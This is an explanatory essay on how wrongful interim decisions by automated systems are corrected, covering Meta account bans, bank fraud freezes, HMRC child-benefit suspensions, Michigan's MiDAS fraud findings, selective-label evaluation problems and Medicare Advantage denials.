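Nobody outside Meta can say for certain that this ban was a mistake, because Meta hasn't said which rule it thinks she broke. That also makes a mistake harder to correct, since someone who doesn't know which rule they are accused of breaking can't produce the evidence that would clear them.

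Ault's losses also grow the longer her ban lasts. She can't tell her contacts that she hasn't blocked them, and some will drift away. People who work through their accounts lose money too. Camille Hanson and her husband, who are based in Portugal, teach English to nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion over alleged fraud, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which summarizes a *New York Times* investigation. They appealed and lost a week later. "All your information will be permanently deleted," Meta replied, and it ruled out another review. Notebookcheck adds that Meta never identified the offending post.

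The accusation can do as much damage as the lost access. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the *Times* intervened. Even when an appeal restores an account, not everyone who heard the accusation will learn that it was wrong.

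Restoration doesn't always last, either. Meta reinstated one influencer, banned him again days later over copyright, then reinstated him once more. In a 2025 case reported by the BBC and relayed by Slashdot, Meta restored a shop owner's Instagram accounts after the BBC asked about them, then suspended her personal account again five minutes later. Whatever triggered the first suspension was presumably still in place. Time to correction should be measured until the account stays restored, which may require fixing the flag or exempting the account from it.

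Journalists chose these cases because they were striking, so the cases can't show how common wrongful bans are. More than 60,000 people have petitioned Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals, but signing the petition doesn't prove that a signer's ban was wrong.

### Does better AI solve the problem?

In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside moderation firms. It said it would deploy each system once that system had consistently outperformed existing methods. People would keep "a key role" in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against account bans. Appeals that close within minutes are hard to reconcile with that promise, although the speed alone doesn't prove that no person reviewed them.

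Meta told the *Times* that its newer tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 percent more violations, and that its older tools had banned all five accounts the paper asked about. The five cases are still evidence about the appeals, which failed whichever tool made the original mistake, but if Meta is right, they are not evidence against the newer AI.

A 13 percent drop in mistakes would be well worth having, but slower appeals could easily cancel the benefit. If the harm of a wrongful ban grows steadily over time, a 15 percent rise in the average time to correction would leave the total harm unchanged. Meta has published a figure for the drop in mistakes but not for the change in correction time. It says its new AI support assistant typically responds in under five seconds, but a quick reply doesn't shorten a wrongful ban if the assistant can't restore the account.

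Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content on Facebook and Instagram. Users post hundreds of billions of items there each quarter, and even an error rate of 0.01 percent would mean ten million mistakes for every hundred billion posts. The figure also doesn't cover accounts or measure how likely any particular removal is to be wrong. Averages can also hide short spikes in errors. Late in 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false alarms.

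Making it easier to recover an account can also make it easier to steal one. Constantin reports that in May, hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts. A fast appeal process therefore still needs a reliable way to verify who owns the account.

### Stopping short of deletion

The Oversight Board's first decision on an account ban, in June 2026, concerned a user whom Meta had been right to ban. His Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers, and he had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta failed to review the threats promptly and acted only after she complained to employees she knew. Like Rodney, she was affected by an error that the ordinary channels hadn't corrected, but in her case the error was Meta's failure to act, which left her in danger.

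The Board upheld the ban but criticised the system around it. Over 750 people had sent in comments, and many said they couldn't appeal a ban, had never received an explanation, or couldn't download their own content. The Board has no authority to hear such complaints from users.

The Board also found that Instagram has almost nothing between a mild penalty and a permanent ban. Meta had restricted this user ten times, but each restriction only stopped him from broadcasting live video, a feature many people never use. The Board suggested putting an account in read-only mode for a set period instead, so that the owner couldn't post but could still see old photographs and find contacts. For a suspected scammer, the platform would have to block private messages as well.

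Read-only mode would be a much better interim default than a ban for most flagged accounts. It prevents nearly all of the harm that a ban would prevent and does far less harm to an innocent owner. If the platform suspects that a thief controls the account, it should instead lock everyone out until it has checked who the owner is, because a thief with read-only access could still read the owner's messages.

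Deleting the data before appeals are over is much harder to defend. A disabled account can't threaten or defraud anyone, so deletion prevents almost no further harm to other users and makes a mistake impossible to undo. Privacy law and storage costs are reasons to delete data eventually, but they don't require a platform to destroy 20 years of photographs while their owner is still asking what she did wrong. The EU's terrorist-content rule already offers a workable solution by requiring platforms to take material down within an hour of an order but keep a copy for six months in case the order was mistaken.

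## What happens when money is withheld before the facts are checked?

Withheld money is easier to restore than a lost audience or a deleted photograph, provided it comes back before the rent is due.

### From a fraud score to a frozen account

When a customer tries to pay someone, the bank's software compares the payment with the customer's habits and with known frauds, then gives it a risk score. The software may use machine learning, hand-written rules, or both. If the score is high, the bank may decline a card payment, which the customer can often fix by replying to a text message or using another card. It may hold a transfer until staff have spoken to the customer. It may also freeze the whole account, so the customer can't spend their wages or pay bills. If it blocks a credit line instead, the customer can't borrow more but still has to repay the existing debt.

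Because fraud is rare, most flags can be wrong even when the software is good. Suppose, using invented figures, that one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and the software flags 90 percent of the frauds and one in 1,000 of the honest payments. Out of a million payments, it flags 90 frauds and about 1,000 honest payments, so only about 8 percent of its flags are right. Customers may tolerate a false flag if a text message clears it up in a minute. If every flag led to a two-week freeze, the bank would lock out about 11 honest customers for each fraud it stopped.

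Banks pay for many of the frauds they miss. In the UK, minimum standards for reimbursing victims of *authorised push payment fraud*, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money, took effect on 7 October 2024, according to Foot Anstey's *Payment Delays*. When a bank blocks an honest payment, the customer usually bears the late fee, the lost purchase and the hours on the phone. Real banks therefore have the same reason as the bank in the earlier example to freeze payments too readily.

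### What two American banks did

Banks rarely publish how many of their freezes are mistaken or how long they last. The clearest figures come from enforcement cases, which are several years old.

In December 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion for many failings. One was a faulty automated filter for suspicious deposits, which had led the bank to freeze more than a million accounts. Customers lost access to all the money in those accounts for an average of at least two weeks. CPA Practice Advisor (2022) dates the freezes to between 2011 and October 2016. In its announcement, the CFPB did not report how many of these customers were honest, so the filter's false-alarm rate cannot be calculated from it.

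The CFPB also objected that the bank froze accounts "when lesser restraints were available" (*Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.*). Suppose a customer with $1,500 in the bank pays in a $400 cheque that looks forged. Holding only the $400 protects the bank from the bad cheque just as well as freezing all $1,900, and the customer can still pay the rent. According to Klaros, a consultancy, the order bars Wells Fargo from freezing an account if a milder measure, such as a hold on the single item, would prevent further fraud. A hold on one deposit won't be enough, though, if the bank suspects that a criminal opened the account to receive stolen money.

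Bank of America ran a similar filter between September 2020 and June 2021 on prepaid cards that carried unemployment benefits. When a cardholder reported an error, such as a payment they hadn't made, the bank relied solely on the filter to investigate, according to the CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A.*. A simple set of flags could then freeze the card automatically, so someone who reported a theft could lose access to the money left on the card. The CFPB also found that the bank made it very difficult to unfreeze a card. Its order banned the bank from freezing accounts based on an automated filter alone. Fraud models have improved since then, but a more accurate filter would not have returned money any sooner to the innocent cardholders whose accounts it still froze.

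### Seventy-two more hours

British law limits how long a bank may hold a suspicious transfer. A bank normally has to carry out a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024 it has been able to take up to 72 hours longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by a third party, according to DLA Piper's *Payment execution time limits* (2024). The bank may use the extra time only if it establishes those grounds within the normal time limit and needs to question the customer or someone else, and it may not delay the payment for longer than necessary, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024).

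British banks may delay suspicious payments but are not obliged to, as their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), pointed out when it consulted on its guidance. The FCA wants a bank's suspicion to have "an objective factual foundation", according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA updates payments and e-money Approach Document*. An unexplained score would be a weak foundation, much weaker than reports from other victims about the receiving account.

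If a customer orders a payment on Monday, the bank normally has until the end of Tuesday to complete it, and the extension gives it until the end of Friday. The delay could be harmless for a birthday present but very costly for someone who has to complete a house purchase on Wednesday. A bank that asks when the money is needed can investigate the urgent payments first. The 72-hour limit applies only to outgoing payments, so it doesn't stop a bank from keeping an account frozen for weeks.

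### Child benefit and airline records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. At 2026–27 rates, a family gets £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but after accepting a claim for a newborn, HMRC may not hear from the parent again until the child is 16. If the family moves abroad without telling HMRC, the payments can continue for years.

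HMRC looked for these families by asking the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to compare child benefit claims with airline passenger records. This account comes from the public spending watchdog's investigation, National Audit Office (2026), *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error*. The system, which used data matching rather than machine learning, picked out claimants who seemed to have left the UK for at least 12 weeks. Airlines send the passenger records before departure, so the records include people who planned to fly but stayed at home. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data alone could not establish where someone lived.

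HMRC ran a pilot from March to December 2024 with a random sample of 200,000 claimants, of whom 4,262 matched. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff searched payroll tax records for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK. This check removed 527 people, and other checks removed 79 more. HMRC immediately suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and wrote to ask for proof of residence. It eventually found 61 percent of them ineligible. HMRC saw this high rate as support for suspending payments immediately, although 1,411 eligible claimants also lost their payments temporarily.

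### What changed in the first rollout

HMRC began the first full rollout in August 2025. It had planned to use experienced compliance staff, but they weren't available in time, so it brought in temporary workers. Because HMRC thought the payroll check was too complicated for them, it moved the check to the end of the process, after the suspension. Operational staff made this decision at a workshop, and nobody formally assessed the risk.

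Anyone who had travelled to a country in the European Economic Area now also received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The Home Office also searched five years of travel records instead of one. HMRC had not planned the longer search and noticed it only after the rollout had begun.

By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants before any of them could reply. Some had cancelled a trip at the last minute. Others had flown out and come home by ferry or train, which the data didn't cover. People in Northern Ireland were especially at risk of wrongful suspension, because they could fly out of the UK, return through Ireland and cross the land border without their return being recorded. Some of the suspended claims were for children born after the parent's supposed absence.

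HMRC told the auditors that staff, rather than an automated system, decided each suspension. Their involvement did little to prevent the errors, because HMRC had postponed the check that would have given them independent evidence.

| Week beginning, 2025 | New enquiries | Open enquiries | Calls from claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | 268 | 1,755 | 141 |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 5,252 | 403 |
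| 6 October | 4,024 | 12,507 | 1,486 |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 21,769 | 2,798 |
| 3 November | 0 | 15,015 | 2,803 |

Open enquiries grew twelvefold in six weeks. HMRC realised it needed to act only around mid-October, partly because claimants had a month to answer and replies to the first large batch of letters, sent in mid-September, weren't due until then. By that time HMRC had opened more than 13,000 enquiries. It opened another 5,240 in the week beginning 20 October, the most in any week, and stopped at the end of the month.

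HMRC then reacted fairly quickly. It trained the new staff to do a simplified payroll check and had automatically reinstated 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also apologised and let other claimants confirm by phone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents.

### How many suspensions were mistaken?

The auditors compared the outcomes of the pilot and the first rollout as they stood in April 2026.

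| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Still undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The National Audit Office wrote in its press release that "over 8000 genuine, eligible claimants" had lost their payments without warning. That figure fits the 8,829 people who had to prove their eligibility, but it leaves out the 5,327 whose payments HMRC had also stopped before the payroll check cleared them. The better count of false alarms includes both groups, which total 14,156 people, or 59 percent of those suspended.

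The true number could be somewhat lower or higher. HMRC accepted weaker evidence in the rollout than in the pilot, so it may have cleared some people who really had moved abroad. It also ended payments to anyone who didn't reply, so the 9,010 may include eligible parents who missed the letter or gave up on the form. Of the 628 undecided cases, 507 were claims that HMRC had first judged ineligible and then reopened at the claimant's request.

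Postponing the payroll check explains many of the errors but not all. If HMRC had done the check first, 5,327 people would have kept their payments. Of the other 18,467 people, 48 percent turned out to be eligible, compared with 39 percent of those suspended in the pilot. The longer search period and the easier phone process probably account for much of the difference.

### Waiting for the money to come back

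HMRC could not say how long it took on average to reinstate a payment, but the dates allow a rough estimate. It had completed 76 percent of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93 percent by the end of December. It made the last suspensions in October, so the remaining 7 percent, or about 1,000 claimants, waited at least two months. For a family with two children, two months of benefit is about £390 at 2026–27 rates.

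As of April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation, or about £63 each. Only one in every 280 people who had been eligible all along received anything. HMRC cited the low compensation and the small number of complaints as signs that claimants' experience had not been so bad. They may show that most families coped for a few weeks until the arrears arrived. But claimants had to demonstrate financial loss or distress to get compensation, and a parent who had just collected bank statements and doctors' letters might not have wanted to start another claim.

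### Was it worth stopping the payments first?

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, about half of the £128 million it had expected for the year. These savings are before the cost of the staff and the 22,500 phone calls.

HMRC could have saved most of that money without stopping payments before asking questions. A month of benefit for a family with two children is about £195, so if HMRC had given everyone a month to respond and then stopped paying the ineligible claimants, the delay would have cost roughly £1.8 million across the 9,010 ineligible claims. That is 3 percent of the estimated savings, and HMRC could have tried to recover it afterwards.

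The first rollout produced 14,156 false alarms and 9,010 correct suspensions. The action-threshold formula justified suspending first only if the average false alarm did less than about £124 of harm. In the pilot, where most suspensions were correct, the threshold was £310. A family that gets its arrears within three weeks may suffer less harm than that, while one that misses a rent payment may suffer far more. The case for immediate suspension was therefore plausible in the pilot but much weaker in the rollout, even before counting the damage to public trust.

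When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it stopped suspending payments before claimants had a chance to respond. Claimants now have at least a month to reply while payments continue. If they don't, HMRC suspends the payments and gives them another month before making a final decision. Staff do the payroll check before sending any letter, and the travel data now include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC also excludes people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four.

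HMRC's new process began with 50 new cases a week, all checked by a separate team, and moved to 100 a week in the second half of April. At that pace, HMRC would need about four and a half years to open as many cases as it did between August and October 2025. Its forecast of £366 million in savings over five years assumed that it would find 75,000 ineligible claims, or nearly 290 a week. To come close, it will have to open far more cases each week, and the new process has not yet been shown to work at that scale.

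### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

HMRC mainly stopped paying people. In Michigan, a computer system also caused the state to take money that people already had.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013. It used logic trees (*Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, Justia, 2023), which are fixed chains of if-then rules, not machine learning. Gilman (2026) reports in *Code and Consequences* that the agency laid off a third of its staff around the same time, including nearly all its fraud investigators.

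MiDAS searched six years of records for discrepancies. One common mistake came from spreading the earnings an employer had reported for a quarter evenly over its weeks. For example, someone might earn $1,000 a week for six weeks, lose the job, and truthfully report no income for the other seven. MiDAS would calculate an income of $462 for every week of the quarter and treat the seven honest reports as false.

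The system then posted a questionnaire to the person's online account and gave them ten days to answer. Many people had stopped claiming years earlier and had no reason to log in, and the agency didn't email, write or phone to alert them. If anyone failed to answer, or picked certain multiple-choice responses, MiDAS automatically found that they had committed fraud. Their benefits stopped at once, and the agency could demand a penalty of four times the disputed amount.

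MiDAS treated silence as a sign of guilt, though it more likely meant that the person had not read the question. People had 30 days to appeal, but most found out too late, and the agency left more than 90 percent of calls to its helpline unanswered. Michelle Davison learned about the finding against her from a letter saying that the authorities had seized her tax refund, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. An unchecked decision could thus become final because the accused person had not heard of it.

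### How often was MiDAS wrong?

The most widely quoted error rate, 93 percent, comes from an early official review in which the state found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). In a larger review, the agency reversed 85 percent of 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, according to Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It also reversed 44 percent of another 22,589 findings in which MiDAS had referred the case to an investigator.

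The comparison doesn't prove that a human check halved the error rate, because the cases that went to an investigator may have differed from the others. An error rate of 44 percent is also terrible for accusations of fraud.

In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that people had received benefits they shouldn't have, but had not intended to cheat. The accusation of cheating mattered because it could bring a penalty on top of repayment. Someone who had honestly received $500 too much could face a further $2,000 penalty.

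False fraud accusations also brought in revenue. Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that income from fraud penalties rose from around $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year, and that the agency kept defending the system while judges were throwing out its accusations on appeal. A bank that wrongly freezes an account risks losing the customer, but the agency collected money from its mistakes, so it had even less financial reason to look for them.

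### A decade to put it right

Michigan stopped the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, nearly two years after they began. In August 2017, it was still refunding $20.8 million to people whose fraud findings it had reversed. HMRC changed course within weeks of noticing its problem.

Compensation for the other losses took much longer. Claimants sued in 2015, but an appeals court dismissed their case in 2017 because they had missed a filing deadline. The state's supreme court ruled in 2022 that they could receive compensation, and the state agreed to pay $20 million that October, as Michigan Public (2022) reported. A court gave its final approval on 29 January 2024, and the state planned to pay in the following weeks, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). By then, more than ten years had passed since MiDAS made its first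 accusations.

About 3,000 people were eligible for the settlement, an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal costs. Many others whom MiDAS had wrongly accused got nothing because the state had first taken their money before a cut-off date. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, describes people who had lost homes and cars and were still failing credit checks. Many had spent their earlier refunds on lawyers to clear their names.

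Gilman reports that, in a separate case, the state agreed to a $55 million settlement with people who had been forced to repay benefits while their appeals were undecided.

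## Why are the errors of interim decisions hard to count?

HMRC could count most of its mistaken suspensions because, after stopping a family's payments, staff could still find out where the family lived. But many interim decisions remove the evidence that could show they were wrong. A court that detains someone never learns whether they would have come back for trial, and a bank that blocks a payment may never find out whether it was legitimate.

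Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) attributes the name to a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. A label is the outcome of a case, such as whether the defendant returned to court. The labels are selective because earlier decisions determine which cases have them.

### A thousand defendants

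In a hypothetical example, a court detains everyone with a high risk score and releases everyone else. The table uses invented numbers to show what each group would do if released.

| | Would miss court | Would return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Released | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The court can observe only the second row, where 95 percent of people came back. Its records would look the same whether all 200 people in jail would have missed court or none would have. If officials assume every detention was justified, the system appears right in 960 of 1,000 cases. It is actually right in 820, because 70 percent of the people in jail didn't need to be there.

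The same gap affects published accuracy figures for pretrial scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that earlier bail decisions hide the outcomes the scores are meant to predict.

Misses are much easier to see, since the court knows who failed to turn up. D'Amour describes a similar imbalance in lending, where a default costs the lender money but a wrongful refusal, which nobody observes, mainly harms the applicant. An organisation that learns only from the errors it can see will tend to become stricter. In triage the imbalance is reversed. A hospital soon discovers that a patient it rushed in had a minor complaint, but the operator of a triage app may never hear from someone wrongly told to stay at home.

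Retraining the model won't necessarily help. If the score rated those 200 people as high risk because they had no fixed address, the court's new data will contain 800 people with an address and nobody without one, so nothing in the data can correct the rating. If engineers instead record each detention as a missed court date, the new model will learn that people without an address always miss court.

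*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a model's refusals can hide its errors. In lending terms, there are two types of applicant, nine in ten are of the first type, and everyone would repay. If the model starts with even a slight preference for the second type, it refuses everyone of the first type. The new data then covers only applicants of the second type, who all repay, so retraining pushes the preference to the maximum the model allows. Retraining on results from all applicants would have removed the preference altogether.

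### Why appeals don't fill the gap

Appeals reveal some mistakes because someone reviews the case again. The best-known figures come from Medicare Advantage, private health plans that cover about 33 million Americans in place of the government's own Medicare insurance. These plans often require approval before a treatment, and a refusal takes effect at once, though the patient can appeal. Insurers may use AI to review requests, but the figures don't separate AI decisions from staff decisions.

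Insurers refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in whole or in part in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). KFF, a health policy research organisation, calculated this from data that insurers must file with the government. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and insurers reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed refusals at least in part.

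The four-in-five reversal rate covers only refusals that were appealed, and 88.5 percent were not. Reversals make up 9 percent of all refusals, so even if every appeal reached the right answer, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9 to 98 percent. The share could be below 9 percent if some reversals relied on new evidence. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked a document, in which case the insurer could have been right to refuse on the evidence it had.

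People who appeal are unlikely to be typical. They may have stronger cases, more persistent doctors or more expensive treatments at stake. Suppose two insurers each refuse 1,000 requests and reverse 93 of 115 appeals. Their appeal statistics are identical, but the first could have made 130 mistakes and the second 600, if most of the affected patients appealed at the first and gave up at the second. An insurer could even raise its overturn rate by making appeals so tedious that only people with very strong cases file them.

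The overturn rate also varies widely between types of care. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general, covers admissions to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of refusals, and insurers reversed 95 percent of those. The overturn rate was 43 percent for inpatient rehabilitation and 36 percent for long-term care hospitals, according to MedCity News (2026).

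KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts the overall overturn rate for 2025 at 67 percent. Its figures cover only non-urgent requests at the largest insurers, so the drop from the earlier 80.7 percent doesn't show that first decisions got better or that appeals got harder to win. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received.

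Reviewers' incentives can also affect how many refusals they reverse. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal, an independent body automatically reviews it. The inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look more carefully at the first appeal, which may be one reason they reverse more refusals than insurers in other programmes.

### What a random audit found

An auditor can avoid relying on appealed cases by choosing cases at random. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2022) draws on a sample of refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Billing experts compared 247 of them with Medicare's rules. Where the dispute was medical, a doctor read the records, and the audit counted the treatment as necessary only if a panel of three doctors agreed.

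The auditors estimated that 13.3 percent of the refused requests met Medicare's rules (uncertainty range 8.9 to 19.3 percent). An earlier review found that insurers reversed about 75 percent of appealed refusals in 2014–2016. The periods differ, and the earlier figure includes refusals to pay for treatment already given, but using the reversal rate as an error rate would probably have overstated the errors by a factor of more than five.

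The insurers' trade group, AHIP, called the audit misleading because insurers had approved 95 percent of requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). At that approval rate, about 0.7 percent of all requests ended in a wrongful refusal. That is a fair measure of how often the whole process goes wrong, but patients who have just been refused and anyone setting an action threshold need to know how often refusals are wrong. A better objection is that the rules on insurers' own medical criteria were vague, so the auditors couldn't always tell whether a refusal had been improper.

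The audit also found errors that appeals had missed. Insurers had reversed every appealed wrongful refusal in the sample, but only about a fifth of all the wrongful refusals in it within three months.

Such audits are slow and expensive. This one appeared almost three years after the refusals, and halving its margin of uncertainty would require reviewing roughly four times as many cases. Audits also work only when the file shows whether the decision was right. A doctor can judge from medical records whether a scan was necessary, but no expert can tell from a court file whether a detained person would have returned to court.

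### Letting some flagged cases through

The most direct way to learn about those people is to release a few of them at random. If the court in the example released 100 out of 2,000 flagged defendants and 70 came back, it could estimate that between about 61 and 79 percent of flagged defendants would return, but the test would also lead to around 30 missed court dates.

A bank can do this more easily. In the earlier invented example, about 8 percent of the bank's fraud flags were right. If the bank let through 100 flagged payments chosen at random, about eight would be fraudulent. At £1,000 each, refunding the victims would cost about £8,000. The bank could leave out very large payments, but then it would learn nothing about those from the test.

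Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers, as the bail studies did, creates no new risks. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 randomly assigned defendants, and 80 miss court. A strict judge releases 800 of 1,000, and 50 miss court. The lenient judge's 100 extra releases led to 30 more missed court dates, so about 70 of the 100 extra people the strict judge detained would have come back. The comparison can't show how many of the people whom both judges would detain would have come back.

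Some researchers fill that gap with an assumption. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a method that counts a case as a bad outcome if several experts consistently reject it. This may be reasonable when experts are good at spotting hopeless cases, but the method would count any mistake they all share as a correct decision.

Replacing many judges with one automatic rule would remove this source of evidence, because people with the same record would always get the same decision. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, faced a similar problem when they tried to improve the PSA, whose formula is fixed. They considered the worst outcome the data allowed and changed the formula only if the new one was unlikely to do worse. For the bail recommendation, the data were too noisy to justify any change,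 so they kept the old formula. This is a sensible precaution against new harm, but it also preserves any false alarms the old formula was already causing.

### Watching before acting

An organisation can also run a new system alongside current practice without letting it affect anyone. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* calls this *silent* evaluation. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, for example, researchers at GOSH, a London children's hospital, had a model predict the length of 1,052 stays over six months in 2024 and kept the predictions hidden from clinicians. Every stay eventually ended, so the researchers could check every prediction.

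A court could count some of a system's false alarms by running it silently, without acting on its recommendations. Suppose the system would have detained 200 people, of whom the judges released 120. If 100 of those 120 returned to court, the system would have produced at least 100 false alarms. The court couldn't tell whether the 80 people the judges detained would also have returned. The silent run has to come first, because once the court detains people on the system's recommendation, it can no longer see whether they would have returned.

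As a student, D'Amour advised a small-loans company that wanted to test software on its old applications. The records showed what happened when loan officers approved someone the software would have refused. They couldn't show whether the people the officers refused would have repaid, so the company couldn't check the software's decisions to approve those people.

Silent testing delays any benefit from the system and can't show how staff will respond to the advice. It also has few agreed standards, and hospitals run it in very different ways, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

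### Reporting a range

When nobody can recover the missing outcomes, an evaluator can still report the range of possible error counts. In the table of 1,000 defendants, that range is zero to 200 false alarms. D'Amour explains that when evaluators compare software with human decision-makers, the range widens with the number of people the software would approve but the humans refused. Combining the records of strict and lenient officers can narrow the range.

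A single exact figure needs stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives one by assuming that the recorded facts account for who was released, and that everyone had some chance of release whatever their record. The first assumption is often doubtful. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that judges probably act on information that isn't in the data. For example, a judge might release only one of two people with identical records because that person's sister had offered them a room. The released person's good behaviour would then be weak evidence of how the other would have behaved.

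Ranges can also make retraining safer. Valdrighi and colleagues train their model against the worst plausible outcomes for refused applicants, instead of ignoring those applicants. In a simulated lending test, this worked almost as well as training on everyone's actual results. But the method needs a plausible range as input, and a range from "certain to repay" to "certain to default" provides little information.

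### Is it acceptable to randomize liberty or care?

Releasing defendants by lottery is hard to defend to those who stay detained. They are entitled to a reason for their detention, and a researcher's need for a comparison group isn't one. Random release can also harm people who never agreed to take part, such as someone a released defendant attacks. Sending home a random sample of patients who might have an emergency would be plainly wrong.

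The usual reply is that a court that uses a score without measuring its errors is already experimenting on everyone it detains, without collecting the results. In the invented example, the court is holding 140 people in jail for no good reason and will never find out.

This is a good argument for measuring the system, but it doesn't justify every experiment. Releasing someone who would have been jailed based on the score at least benefits that person, while jailing someone who would have been released does not. A court could therefore use the lottery only to release people, and only borderline defendants whose charges don't involve violence. This would still put other people at some risk, so legislators or senior judges should publicly approve the plan rather than leave it to a software supplier.

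Randomizing something milder is often enough. The Dane County trial randomized only whether the judge saw the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues explain that this design can show which approach causes more false alarms, even though nobody knows the total for either. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge releases 720, of whom 630 come back. With it, the judge releases 700, of whom 600 come back. Because the groups are alike, about the same number in each would have come back if everyone had been released. Seeing the score must therefore have led to about 30 more needless detentions. We can conclude this only if the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision.

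A triage service could give everyone the usual advice and then, as an extra check, phone a random sample of the people it told to stay at home.

### How long did correction take, and for whom?

An average time to correction can hide missed deadlines, and it can also leave out the people who were never restored. Suppose a bank wrongly freezes 100 accounts. It restores 60 after two days and 20 after ten, and the other 20 customers never get their money back. The average for the restored accounts is four days. If the bank then makes its appeal form so tedious that the ten-day group gives up too, the average falls to two days, even though twice as many customers have lost their money for good.

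The bank should instead report that it restored 60 percent of wrongly frozen accounts within two days and 80 percent within ten, and never restored the other 20 percent. It should count open cases as still waiting rather than leave them out until they close.

Organisations rarely publish how widely waiting times vary. HMRC could not even give an average time for its reinstatements. Medicare Advantage insurers now have to publish average and median times for their first decisions, and the median was about one day in 2025, but KFF notes that they don't have to publish the range. A median of one day is possible even if many patients wait close to the 14-day legal limit for non-urgent requests. According to AHCA/NCAL's *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates*, a nursing-home industry statement about the inspector general's findings, patients who appealed a refusal of skilled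 nursing care waited six days on average for a decision and 17 percent waited ten days or more, but these figures leave out everyone who never appealed.

The 2022 audit does include them, because HHS OIG chose its cases at random. It found that insurers had reversed about a fifth of wrongful refusals within three months, which is one point on the curve that organisations should be publishing. A reversal only gives permission for treatment, and in one of the audited cases a cancer patient waited five weeks for permission to have a scan. To measure the full time to correction, auditors would need to follow each wrongful refusal in their sample until the patient was treated.

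## How does the time to correction depend on review capacity?

Even an organisation with a fair appeals process and careful staff can take weeks to correct a mistake, because each case has to wait its turn. The wait depends on *review capacity*, the number of cases that reviewers can decide in a given time, and on how much of that capacity incoming cases use.

In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random at an average rate of λ a day, and reviewers who always have work can decide an average of μ a day. The average time from arrival to decision is:

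1 / (μ − λ)

For reviewers who can decide 100 cases a day, this gives:

| New cases a day | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 days |
| 80 | 0.05 days |
| 90 | 0.1 days |
| 95 | 0.2 days |
| 99 | 1 day |
| 100 or more | grows without limit |

The delay rises so steeply because reviewers can't use Monday's idle hours to review cases that arrive on Tuesday. If 30 extra cases arrive at once, a team with ten spare reviews a day clears them in three days, while a team with one spare review a day needs 30 days.

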